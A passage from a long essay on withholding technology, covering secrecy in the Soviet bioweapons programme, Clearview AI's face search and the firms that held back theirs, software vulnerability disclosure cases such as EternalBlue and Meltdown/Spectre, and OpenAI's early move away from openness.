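The Soviet programme is a weaker example than it first seems of Kurzweil's argument that giving up a technology would push the work underground. The Soviet Union started the programme in 1928, when no treaty banned the development of biological weapons, and was already hiding it. When Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a 1938 speech that his country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an attacker, other Soviet leaders considered this a serious indiscretion. The Central Committee also approved the expansion before anyone had signed the Convention.

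The ban gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to hide the programme, as the extra secrecy shows, but it did not create the programme. They could keep it hidden because journalists and doctors could not safely investigate in a closed political system, and because the treaty assured other countries that the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons without giving them a way to check. A ban without verification mainly restrains those who intend to obey it, and the same would be true of a rule about AI models that companies use only internally.

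### What inspectors could have found

Compulsory declarations would have required the Soviet government to list its relevant laboratories, factories and test sites and explain what each one did. It could have lied, but other countries would have had specific claims to check against satellite images, defectors' accounts and reports of unusual outbreaks. A site missing from the declaration would then have been evidence of a violation.

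Inspectors would have had the best chance of finding violations at large installations. They could have asked why a pharmaceutical plant had much more capacity than its products needed, or what the military was testing on an island in the Aral Sea. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, they could have interviewed doctors and mapped the cases within weeks. Meselson's team did this more than a decade later using street maps, gravestones and airport weather records, without access to the laboratory.

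Research would have been much harder to judge. As Tucker points out, offensive and defensive work on disease differ largely in purpose, and scientists may use the same equipment for both. The host can also prepare for a visit. When British and American inspectors toured four Biopreparat sites in 1991, they found spotless production tanks and laboratories stripped of equipment. Inspections might not have proved what the Soviet Union was doing, but repeated visits at short notice would have made the programme harder and more expensive to hide.

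Later attempts to open the sites had mixed results. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let Britain and the United States into its military biological facilities, but talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. American and European governments had much more success opening Biopreparat's institutes and the agricultural sites by paying to convert them to civilian work. Joint research gave American scientists access to laboratories that had once been top secret, though some members of Congress objected that it could keep the old weapons teams together.

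Governments also tried to repair the Convention. The reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes a draft protocol under which inspectors would have visited declared sites regularly and investigated suspicious ones. In early 2001 negotiators still disagreed about how extensive the visits should be, and the Convention has no formal verification system to this day.

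## Clearview AI and the face search that larger firms held back

Google and Facebook each built a tool that could identify a stranger from a photograph and decided not to release it. Clearview AI, a small New York company, then built a similar tool and sold it. The case tests whether withholding a technology delays other firms long enough to matter when the field's leaders are the ones withholding it.

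### How face search works

A face search engine has to build its collection before anyone can use it. Programs called crawlers download pictures of faces from public web pages. Software then turns each face into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and stores it with a link to the page where the picture appeared. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on Clearview, describes the numbers as the geometry of the face, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the jaw. This is a slight simplification, because modern systems learn from many labelled photographs to give pictures of the same person similar vectors, and a single number need not match any feature that a human would name.

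When a user uploads a new photograph, the engine computes its vector and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is the distance

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

where a and b are two faces' vectors, each with n numbers. A small distance suggests the same person. The engine returns the closest pictures and their links, which often lead to a name.

The result is a list of lookalikes that may include the right person. If a stranger's picture had a one in 100 million chance of passing as a match, a search of three billion pictures would return about 30 wrong matches. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, every match is someone else.

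### What Google and Facebook withheld

Google's Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that face search was the one technology the company had developed and decided to hold back. He thought it too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's. Kashmir Hill, the *New York Times* reporter who later exposed Clearview, recounted his statement in an interview carried by KUNC (2023), a public radio station in Colorado.

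Facebook was quieter, but in 2023 Hill reported that engineers at both companies had built tools several years earlier that they claimed could recognise and name any face. At an internal meeting in 2021, Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive at Facebook's parent company, said that wide access to such technology was "a debate we need to have with the public", according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

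The companies' motives are disputed. The New Statesman reports that the companies thought face search was too dangerous and too easily abused, while Creative Good's *Facial recognition and the end of privacy*, a note on a radio interview with Hill, mentions fear of bad publicity. Both motives are plausible, but fear of bad publicity restrains only a company with a reputation to lose.

Hill told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that technology companies "had all agreed" nobody should build an app that identifies strangers. This seems to have been an attitude shared by well-known firms rather than a pact like the one Szilard proposed. Joliot's objection to Szilard still applies, though. He thought an agreement would succeed only if it covered everyone likely to do the work.

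Facebook and Google also withheld much less than it seems, because they kept back a product but helped spread the method. Facebook's researchers published a paper on their face recognition system, DeepFace, in 2014, and Google's published one on FaceNet in 2015.

### What Clearview needed

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. Hill exposed the company in The New York Times' *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020), which describes Ton-That as an Australian programmer whose best-known earlier work included an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photographs. Ton-That had no laboratory like Google's and didn't need one, because other people had already done most of the research. Hill said in a talk at the University of Virginia School of Law that she had interviewed many of these researchers, and that everyone in the chain had assumed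 someone else would deal with the consequences for society.

Clearview also got its photographs for free. It copied them from the public internet, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo, without asking the people in them. Hill told EFF, an American digital rights group, that the database held three billion faces by January 2020. Facebook had held back its own face search engine, but it hosted some of the pictures that a competitor needed to build one.

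Clearview first raised about $8.4 million, a small sum compared with the research budgets of Google or Facebook. It reportedly charged a tenth of what competitors did. Chicago's police paid $49,875 for two years.

Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning applies to firms like Clearview AI, which was skilled enough to apply published results but perhaps not to discover them. Wiener had warned that others would build what he withheld, and in this case the leading firms had already made most of the components available.

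### A secretive seller

Clearview kept itself secret as well. It published false information about its address and employees, and the founders' social media accounts disappeared. It gave free trials to individual police officers, so some departments did not know their staff were using it. By early 2020, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the service, according to a company figure that Hornyak repeats in the *Literary Review*. Yet Clearview had been selling to police since 2017 with little public attention, according to DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020).

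Hill discovered that Clearview, a company the public knew little about, closely monitored whom the police searched for. A detective in Texas agreed to help her and uploaded her photograph. The New Statesman recounts that within seconds, Clearview's technical support rang him to ask why he was searching for a *Times* reporter.

Her article appeared on 18 January 2020. Security specialist Bruce Schneier's *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (2020) quotes her report that the app contained code for pairing it with augmented-reality glasses, which could let a wearer identify people on the street. She also found that Clearview had licensed the app to a handful of companies for security.

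A data breach the next month showed this was an understatement. The customer list covered about 2,200 organisations in 27 countries, including Bank of America and the department stores Macy's and Kohl's. The grocery billionaire John Catsimatidis had tried the app on shoplifters in one of his stores and used it to identify a man his daughter was seeing. The public learned from a journalist and a leak that ordinary firms had acquired the tool Google thought too dangerous to release.

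Within three weeks of Hill's article, before news of the breach, Twitter, Google and Facebook told Clearview to stop taking pictures from their sites. Newcomb (2020) reported in *What is Clearview AI* that Twitter also demanded that Clearview delete the pictures it already had. Ton-That answered that the US First Amendment gave him a right to public data. The database kept growing, to 30 billion images by 2023 and later to more than 60 billion.

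### What the large firms' restraint achieved

By holding back face search, Google and Facebook probably did delay one harm, its casual use by stalkers. Either company could have offered it to hundreds of millions of people, and Facebook already had names attached to the faces. Their restraint did not prevent this use entirely, because PimEyes, a website that lets the public search by face, also started in 2017, though it was little known and reached fewer people than a Facebook feature would have.

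Any delay in police or corporate use is much harder to find. Clearview began selling six years after Schmidt's statement, but the growth of online photographs and better algorithms explain that gap well enough without assuming that Google's restraint held anyone back.

The firms' silence may instead have delayed the laws. Schmidt's announcement may have been unhelpful because legislators learned from it both that the tool existed and that a responsible company was withholding it. The companies could have demonstrated the technology to lawmakers in 2011 without releasing anything, and that would have made the danger vivid.

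Still, the record suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle to regulation. In 2008, Illinois legislators passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get people's permission before scanning their faces, without needing to see a working face search engine. In 2023, more than three years after Hill exposed Clearview, she was still saying that the United States had no federal law addressing what the company had done. Only a modest share of the blame for that belongs to the firms that stayed silent, and American lawmakers outside a few states did not use whatever extra time the firms' restraint gave them.

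### Wrongful arrests

In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on warrants from Louisiana, where he had reportedly never been. Someone there had used a stolen credit card to buy two purses for more than $8,000. A detective relied solely on a face recognition match to seek the warrant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Black plaintiffs over misidentification by facial recognition grow* (2023). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 515* attributes the match to Clearview and notes that the legal documents did not mention face recognition. Reid spent six days in jail. The sheriff's office settled with him for $200,000 in 2025.

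Angela Lipps lost far more time after officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photograph from a suspect's fake identity card through face search and got Lipps's social media picture as a possible lead. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* identifies the software as Clearview's. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after bank records placed her in Tennessee.

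The police seem mostly at fault here. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that Fargo's then police chief admitted detectives had wrongly assumed that someone had also checked the bank's surveillance pictures through the system. Part of Lipps's detention concerned unrelated probation violations. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, and no court has yet ruled on her claims.

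Another supplier's system misidentified Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan held for nearly thirty hours in 2020. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face recognition matches, across all suppliers, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. The true number is probably higher, because defendants may never learn that face recognition was used to identify them if police leave the search out of their paperwork, as in Reid's case.

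### The company's defence

Clearview argues that it collects only what anyone can see online and that its results are leads, which investigators must support with other evidence. In a press release, the company claimed that its search had helped solve thousands of cases, including murders, frauds and crimes against children, and had helped identify victims and missing people.

The total comes from the company and is hard to check, but some of the successes are real. Police used the software to identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Defence lawyers in Florida used it to find a witness, and a court dismissed a vehicular homicide charge against their client. New Jersey's attorney general confirmed that it had helped identify a child predator, but still banned the state's police from using it.

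These benefits count against total suppression, much as insulin's did. They do less to justify how Clearview introduced its search. Police could have used the same search under a warrant requirement, with a record of every query and a duty to tell defendants when it had been used. Clearview's early secrecy left the public no chance to ask for such terms.

### What the law managed to stop

The clearest restraint on corporate use came from Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the state's biometric law in May 2020, four months after the exposé. In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most businesses and private bodies access to its database. The settlement left sales to government agencies largely intact. Once people knew whom to sue, one state's law limited corporate use in a way that the large firms' restraint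 had not.

Efforts to compensate people have gone worse. Eleven class actions were combined in one federal court in Illinois, and the possible damages were far more than Clearview could pay. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* describes the unusual deal the two sides agreed on. If the company went public or changed hands, the people in its database would share a payment equal to 23 per cent of its value as of September 2023. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 per cent of its revenue over a set period. Class members in Illinois would get ten shares of the payment each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

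The deal tied the victims' compensation to the success of the business they were suing, and it did not stop the company from collecting faces. All eight original representatives refused it, and the lead lawyers replaced them. According to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*, 23 state attorneys general also opposed it. An appeals court threw the deal out on 13 July 2026 because people with different interests had not had separate representatives. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with the payment in equity or the lack of a ban on collecting faces. A California case is due before a jury in March 2027.

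European regulators have fined Clearview, but the fines are hard to collect. The Dutch authority imposed a €30.5 million fine in 2024, and France and Italy have also fined the company. According to Lupa.cz, Clearview has never appointed the EU representative that the law requires, which complicates enforcement.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2023, but a higher tribunal restored the commissioner's jurisdiction in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the company's challenge a year later. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's arguments that a deletion order could end its business and that face search does not count as monitoring people's behaviour, an activity that would bring a foreign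 firm under the law.

Canadian courts have been firmer. Borden Ladner Gervais' *Beyond BC* (2026) reports that British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a finding in February 2026 that Clearview had broken the province's privacy law. The court held that the law applied even though the company had stopped doing business there, and that posting photographs on social media did not make them free for anyone to collect. Clearview no longer offers its service in Canada, Britain or the EU, but leaving those markets doesn't remove anyone's face from its database.

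### Clearview in 2026

The company's main growth is now with the US government. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million in September 2025. Customs and Border Protection ordered 15 licences for $225,000 in February 2026, according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, told federal auditors in May 2024 that they had no plans to use external face recognition. But they bought a Clearview subscription in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*.

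Clearview has also built a more intrusive tool. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* describes InquiryIQ, an AI tool that would take the result of a face search and look for the person's possible address, employer, arrest history and associates. In 2022 Clearview stressed that its product left such research to the investigator, but a patent application it filed in 2020 already covered retrieving names and addresses. The company says it has never offered InquiryIQ to customers and has no plans to release it in its current form. Like Google in 2011, Clearview is holding back a tool by choice, and nobody outside the company can require it to keep doing so.

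## Software flaws kept secret, and flaws disclosed under embargo

Google and Facebook decided for themselves how long to hold back face search. People who find security flaws in software have argued for decades about how long to keep a flaw secret and who should decide. They have tried silence, immediate publication and most options in between, often enough that researchers can measure some of the results. The company that made a faulty program is usually the only one that can repair it, so keeping the flaw secret from a distrusted company leaves its customers exposed.

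### Flaws, exploits and patches

All large programs contain mistakes. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) cite estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, and at most a tenth as many after a thorough review. A *vulnerability* is a mistake that weakens security, for example by letting an outsider run programs on someone else's computer. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the people who install it.

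A vulnerability is called a *zero-day* as long as the software's maker has released no patch for it. Some firms look for zero-days, write exploits for them and sell the exploits to governments, so their income depends on the maker not finding out. One team, though, told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its vulnerabilities to disappear after 18 months, because it could then sell its customers new ones. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) notes that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a vulnerability than the software's maker will. A firm can therefore profit from the public's exposure by keeping a flaw secret, contrary to the assumption that secrecy protects against corporate exploitation.

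### Silence, deadlines and immediate publication

Someone who finds a vulnerability can say nothing, as an intelligence agency does when it wants to use the flaw. At the other extreme, the finder can publish everything immediately, which informs users and attackers at the same time.

*Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and both publish the details on an agreed date. Finders usually set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the patch is ready. CERT/CC, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

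Embargoes have deadlines because software makers have often ignored private reports. Bellovin (2011), in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, writes that too many companies respond by denying the flaw, questioning the finder's competence or trying to suppress the report with legal action. He thinks many flaws get fixed only because someone has published them or threatened to.

In about 1991, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin discovered a way to plant false entries in the system that translates internet names into network addresses. He wrote a paper about it but didn't publish it, sharing it only with trusted colleagues and CERT, who probably shared it further. Attackers eventually started using the method. Bellovin never found out whether someone had leaked it, stolen it or rediscovered it. He concluded that withholding the paper had been wrong and had mainly delayed countermeasures.

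### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit for Microsoft Windows that it called EternalBlue. The agency used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Staff also knew how dangerous EternalBlue was, and some officials discussed telling Microsoft. In the early years, when the exploit tended to crash the computers it attacked, a senior supervisor had to approve its use against each target.

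In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April. Because it was a working exploit and not just a description of the flaw, even unskilled attackers could use it.

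On 12 May hackers released WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself. The US government later blamed North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*. It disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil. Britain's health department later put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million, and one widely quoted estimate of the worldwide loss was $4 billion.

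NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, through a tampered update to an accounting program, and spread to multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk. Tom Bossert, the former White House homeland security adviser, later confirmed to Wired an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. Such totals are rough, since they include lost business as well as repairs. EternalBlue accounts for only part of the damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords and could use them to enter patched computers.

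Former officials defended the NSA's decision. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as its deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said the government reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it found to the makers. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how serious the unreported flaws are. The government has a procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. But Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, points out that outsiders do not know whether every flaw goes through it or whether officials ever revisit a decision.

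The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities* argues that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update. They surely would have, but WannaCry's victims had already had two months to install the patch. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the procedure had worked and that the failure came afterwards, when no senior official told the public how urgent the update was. Critics replied that the government had been lucky, because the thieves could have published the exploit in 2014, or before Microsoft had a patch.

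The critics have the stronger argument. The NSA had no commercial motive and kept the flaw from Microsoft, a very large company, yet the theft of the secret still harmed the public. The agency also told Microsoft only after the exploit had lost much of its value. A former official said the tools' intelligence value was "degraded" after the first leak in August 2016, and the government then decided to alert the affected companies.

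### Meltdown and Spectre

A second case, in the same year, followed the rules of coordinated disclosure. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and carrying them out early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces from which another program may be able to work out data it isn't allowed to read. Researchers named two forms of this weakness Meltdown, which mainly affected Intel's chips, and Spectre, which affected nearly every manufacturer's.

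Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Fixing them required changes to processors' internal code, operating systems and web browsers, so Google extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline and the companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Academic teams independently found the same flaws within months, although the underlying design was about twenty years old.

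The secret lasted until early January. Developers of the Linux operating system work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change without properly explaining it. The Register, a technology news site, worked out much of the reason and reported it on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned. Flerov is said to have inferred secrecy in a similar way in 1942, after noticing that papers on fission had stopped appearing.

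Large firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had months to prepare. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had also told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws before it told the US government, whose computer emergency team learned of them when they became public. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws and had informed only companies that could help protect users.

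Smaller companies that could also have protected users had to catch up. Cloud providers rent out computers on which several customers may share a processor, so these flaws were especially serious for them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could start protecting their cloud services during the embargo. Bryan Cantrill, the chief technology officer of a smaller provider called Joyent, complained that others had a six-month head start. Theo de Raadt, who leads the OpenBSD operating system project, called the arrangement "selective disclosure". The embargo helped give customers a good reason to pick one of the largest providers if they wanted a safe cloud service in the first week of January.

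Intel also went on selling processors for seven months to buyers who did not know about the problem. On 29 November 2017 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold about $39 million worth of Intel shares, many of them from stock options he had just exercised. He kept 250,000 shares, the minimum Intel required him to own. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a pre-arranged plan with an automated schedule. But Krzanich had adopted that plan at the end of October, almost five months after Google's report. No public charges followed, and the dates do not establish what he intended. Still, a long embargo needs trading rules for the people inside it, because they know something that the company's other shareholders do not.

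There is a decent case for the embargo. No attacks using these flaws are known to have happened before publication, and telling more companies would have made a leak more likely. Large firms also serve most users. However, the chip makers chose whom to tell, and they had customers to please and reputations to protect. An independent coordinator with nothing to sell would have been a better judge of which small firms to include.

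Project Zero has since tried a more limited way to help outsiders. In July 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker and product were affected and when the deadline would expire, with no technical details. Under Navaie's ladder, AI researchers who delay a release would also have to publish such a notice. With this kind of notice, Joyent would have known to prepare for an unspecified flaw, though attackers might also have started looking for it.

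### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

The risk of keeping a software flaw secret depends heavily on how likely others are to find it independently, and two studies from 2017 measured how often that happens. Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 vulnerabilities in four pieces of software and counted how many had been reported by at least two separate parties. The software's makers had rated most of these vulnerabilities as high or critical.

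| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 (14.0%) |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 (12.7%) |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

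Ablon and Bogart got much lower figures from a different kind of collection. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the stockpile. The figure was 0.87 per cent for a typical 90-day period and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

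The gap comes partly from what each team counted. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to the maker, many of them found with the same automatic testing tools. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could use in an attack, often with different methods, so they may have found flaws that fewer other people would find.

Both methods also miss cases. Once a patch is public, nobody has much reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could see rediscoveries only in the short period before the patch. The records are also incomplete. In 2014 two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's own list credits only one. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would still have looked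 secret, though a government should worry most about this kind of rediscovery.

RAND's low figure also sits awkwardly with another of its results. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability becomes public, using a model in which the risk is the same every year. Under that model, the chance of discovery in any one year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

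which is more than twice 5.76 per cent and close to what Herr and colleagues found. The two RAND figures come from different calculations. For the average life, Ablon and Bogart used only 127 exploits that they knew to be either still secret or publicly disclosed. For the yearly rate, they took the median of the yearly percentages in a larger group, which included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting code. So the often-quoted 5.76 per cent is probably too reassuring for an agency that means to keep a flaw for years. Half of the 127 were expected to be public after about five years, roughly as long as the NSA used EternalBlue.

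Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, thought even that was too long. He told Motherboard, for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average shelf life he had seen was closer to one year. On the other side of the debate, Herr and colleagues withdrew their most alarming claim, that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The claim appeared in their first version in July 2017. They removed the calculation in October because nobody outside the government knows how its flaws differ from ordinary ones.

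A low rediscovery rate would not be enough to decide whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart point out that it could mean vulnerabilities are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one. In that case, fixing a single flaw gives users little protection, because an attacker can find another. But they accept that even a small chance of rediscovery may justify disclosure when the flaw could do great damage.

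### What AI changes

Both studies describe a time when people using fairly simple tools found most vulnerabilities. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that had been known only to attackers. Google's analysts had already seen signs that attackers were preparing to exploit an unidentified flaw, which gave the agent a hint about where to look. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity.

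These announcements show that discovery has become faster, but neither gives a new rediscovery rate, which would require counting how often separate parties using AI report the same flaw. The rate has probably risen. Herr and colleagues noted that when a testing tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to be using it too, and Ablon and Bogart thought that even deeply buried flaws could have a high overlap if many researchers searched in the same way. Thousands of people using a few similar models on the same public code would be searching in much the same way.

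This shortens the time before others find a flaw that someone is keeping secret. It also strengthens the case for giving defenders the tools first, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Project Glasswing. The effect on software as a whole is less clear. If vulnerabilities are fairly scarce, AI could help software makers find and fix most of them, leaving fewer to rediscover. If they are as plentiful as Schneier has argued, attackers and defenders will both keep finding more.

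### How long should the maker get?

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, worked out how a public body such as CERT/CC should choose the deadline. Their model has a maker who decides when to release a patch and a planner who decides when to publish the flaw. In simplified form, if the patch arrives after τ days and the planner publishes after T days, the costs are

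maker's cost = C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

society's cost = C(τ) + L(τ, T)

C is the cost of preparing the patch, which is higher when the maker has to hurry. L is what users lose to attackers before the patch arrives, and λ is the share of that loss that falls on the maker, for example through lost sales. Because λ is less than 1, a maker that delays saves the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of the harm. Without outside pressure, it will therefore usually patch later than is best overall.

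A deadline changes this because users' losses rise faster once the flaw is public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing a patch in τ days costs the maker 900/τ units. Users lose 1 unit a day to attackers who have found the flaw themselves, and 8 units a day after publication. The maker bears a quarter of users' losses.

| Deadline for publication | Patch arrives | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
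| None | Day 60 | 75 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | 60 |
| 10 days | About day 21 | 142 |
| Immediate publication | About day 21 | 212 |

With a 30-day deadline, the maker finishes the patch just in time to avoid the heavier losses. With a shorter deadline, the patch comes out even sooner, but the maker misses the deadline and users are exposed to any attacker in the meantime. In this example, a reasonable deadline works better than secrecy with no deadline, which works better than immediate publication.

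More frequent rediscovery would favour a shorter deadline. If attackers with AI tools raised the loss before publication from 1 unit a day to 4, the best deadline in the example would fall from 30 days to about 21. An even shorter deadline would not help, because this maker would not work any faster.

Arora and colleagues also found that giving a maker more time does not always produce a better patch. Intel's response to Meltdown and Spectre supports this finding. After more than seven months of preparation, Intel had to ask customers on 22 January 2018 to stop installing one of its fixes because it made some computers restart unexpectedly. The model fits this case less well in another respect, because it includes only one maker, while the chip flaws needed repairs from dozens of companies that depended on one another.

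There is fair evidence that disclosure speeds up patches. Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, found in 2010 that it made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Its figures have no comparison group, and makers may have become faster for other reasons, but the team's 90-day limit gave them an obvious reason to patch sooner.

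A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix a flaw, but it doesn't make users install the patch. For this reason, Project Zero changed its rules in 2021 and now usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details if the maker meets the deadline. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, so many of the victims would have needed more than 30 days to install it.

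## OpenAI's turn to secrecy and the models used only inside laboratories

Someone who finds a software flaw can give the maker a deadline to fix it and publish the flaw when the deadline passes. Setting a deadline for an AI company that keeps a model to itself is much harder, because outsiders may not know the model exists. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly to stop a single company from controlling AI, but it now keeps much about its leading models secret.

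### Founded against Google

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' emails, which came out in a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk later brought against Sam Altman. In May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

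Wiener had looked for an industrial group he could trust with the automatic factory but knew of none. Altman and Musk tried to create such a group for AI.

OpenAI (2015) announced in December that it would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Conn (2015) posted a copy of the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. That copy says AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely". The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording within a week, so OpenAI may have made the change very early.

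OpenAI's founders had always meant to withhold some of their work. In June 2015 Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But in an interview at the launch, he said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

### Sharing less as AI advanced

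In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) imagined a race between a careful developer and a careless one. The careful developer needs a lead so that she has time to test her system. If she publishes her methods, the careless developer can copy them and switch on an untested system while she is still testing hers.

His argument assumed that AI could go from weak to superhuman very quickly, and that powerful systems would be hard to control. He accepted that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would stop a sole owner from gaining too much power. But he wasn't very worried about corporate monopoly, because governments could break up or regulate a dominant company, and competitors had overtaken Microsoft after many people feared it would take over the internet.

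On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email recommending the essay and warning him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. The sender's name is blacked out in some copies, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

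Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted his email to defend itself against Musk, but the quotation in the main text of its post ended just before those words.

The emails are good evidence that the safety argument for secrecy was sincere, or at least that OpenAI did not invent it later to protect a product, since it had no product in January 2016. They also show that OpenAI was open partly to help it hire scientists. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He promised that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research.

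### GPT-2

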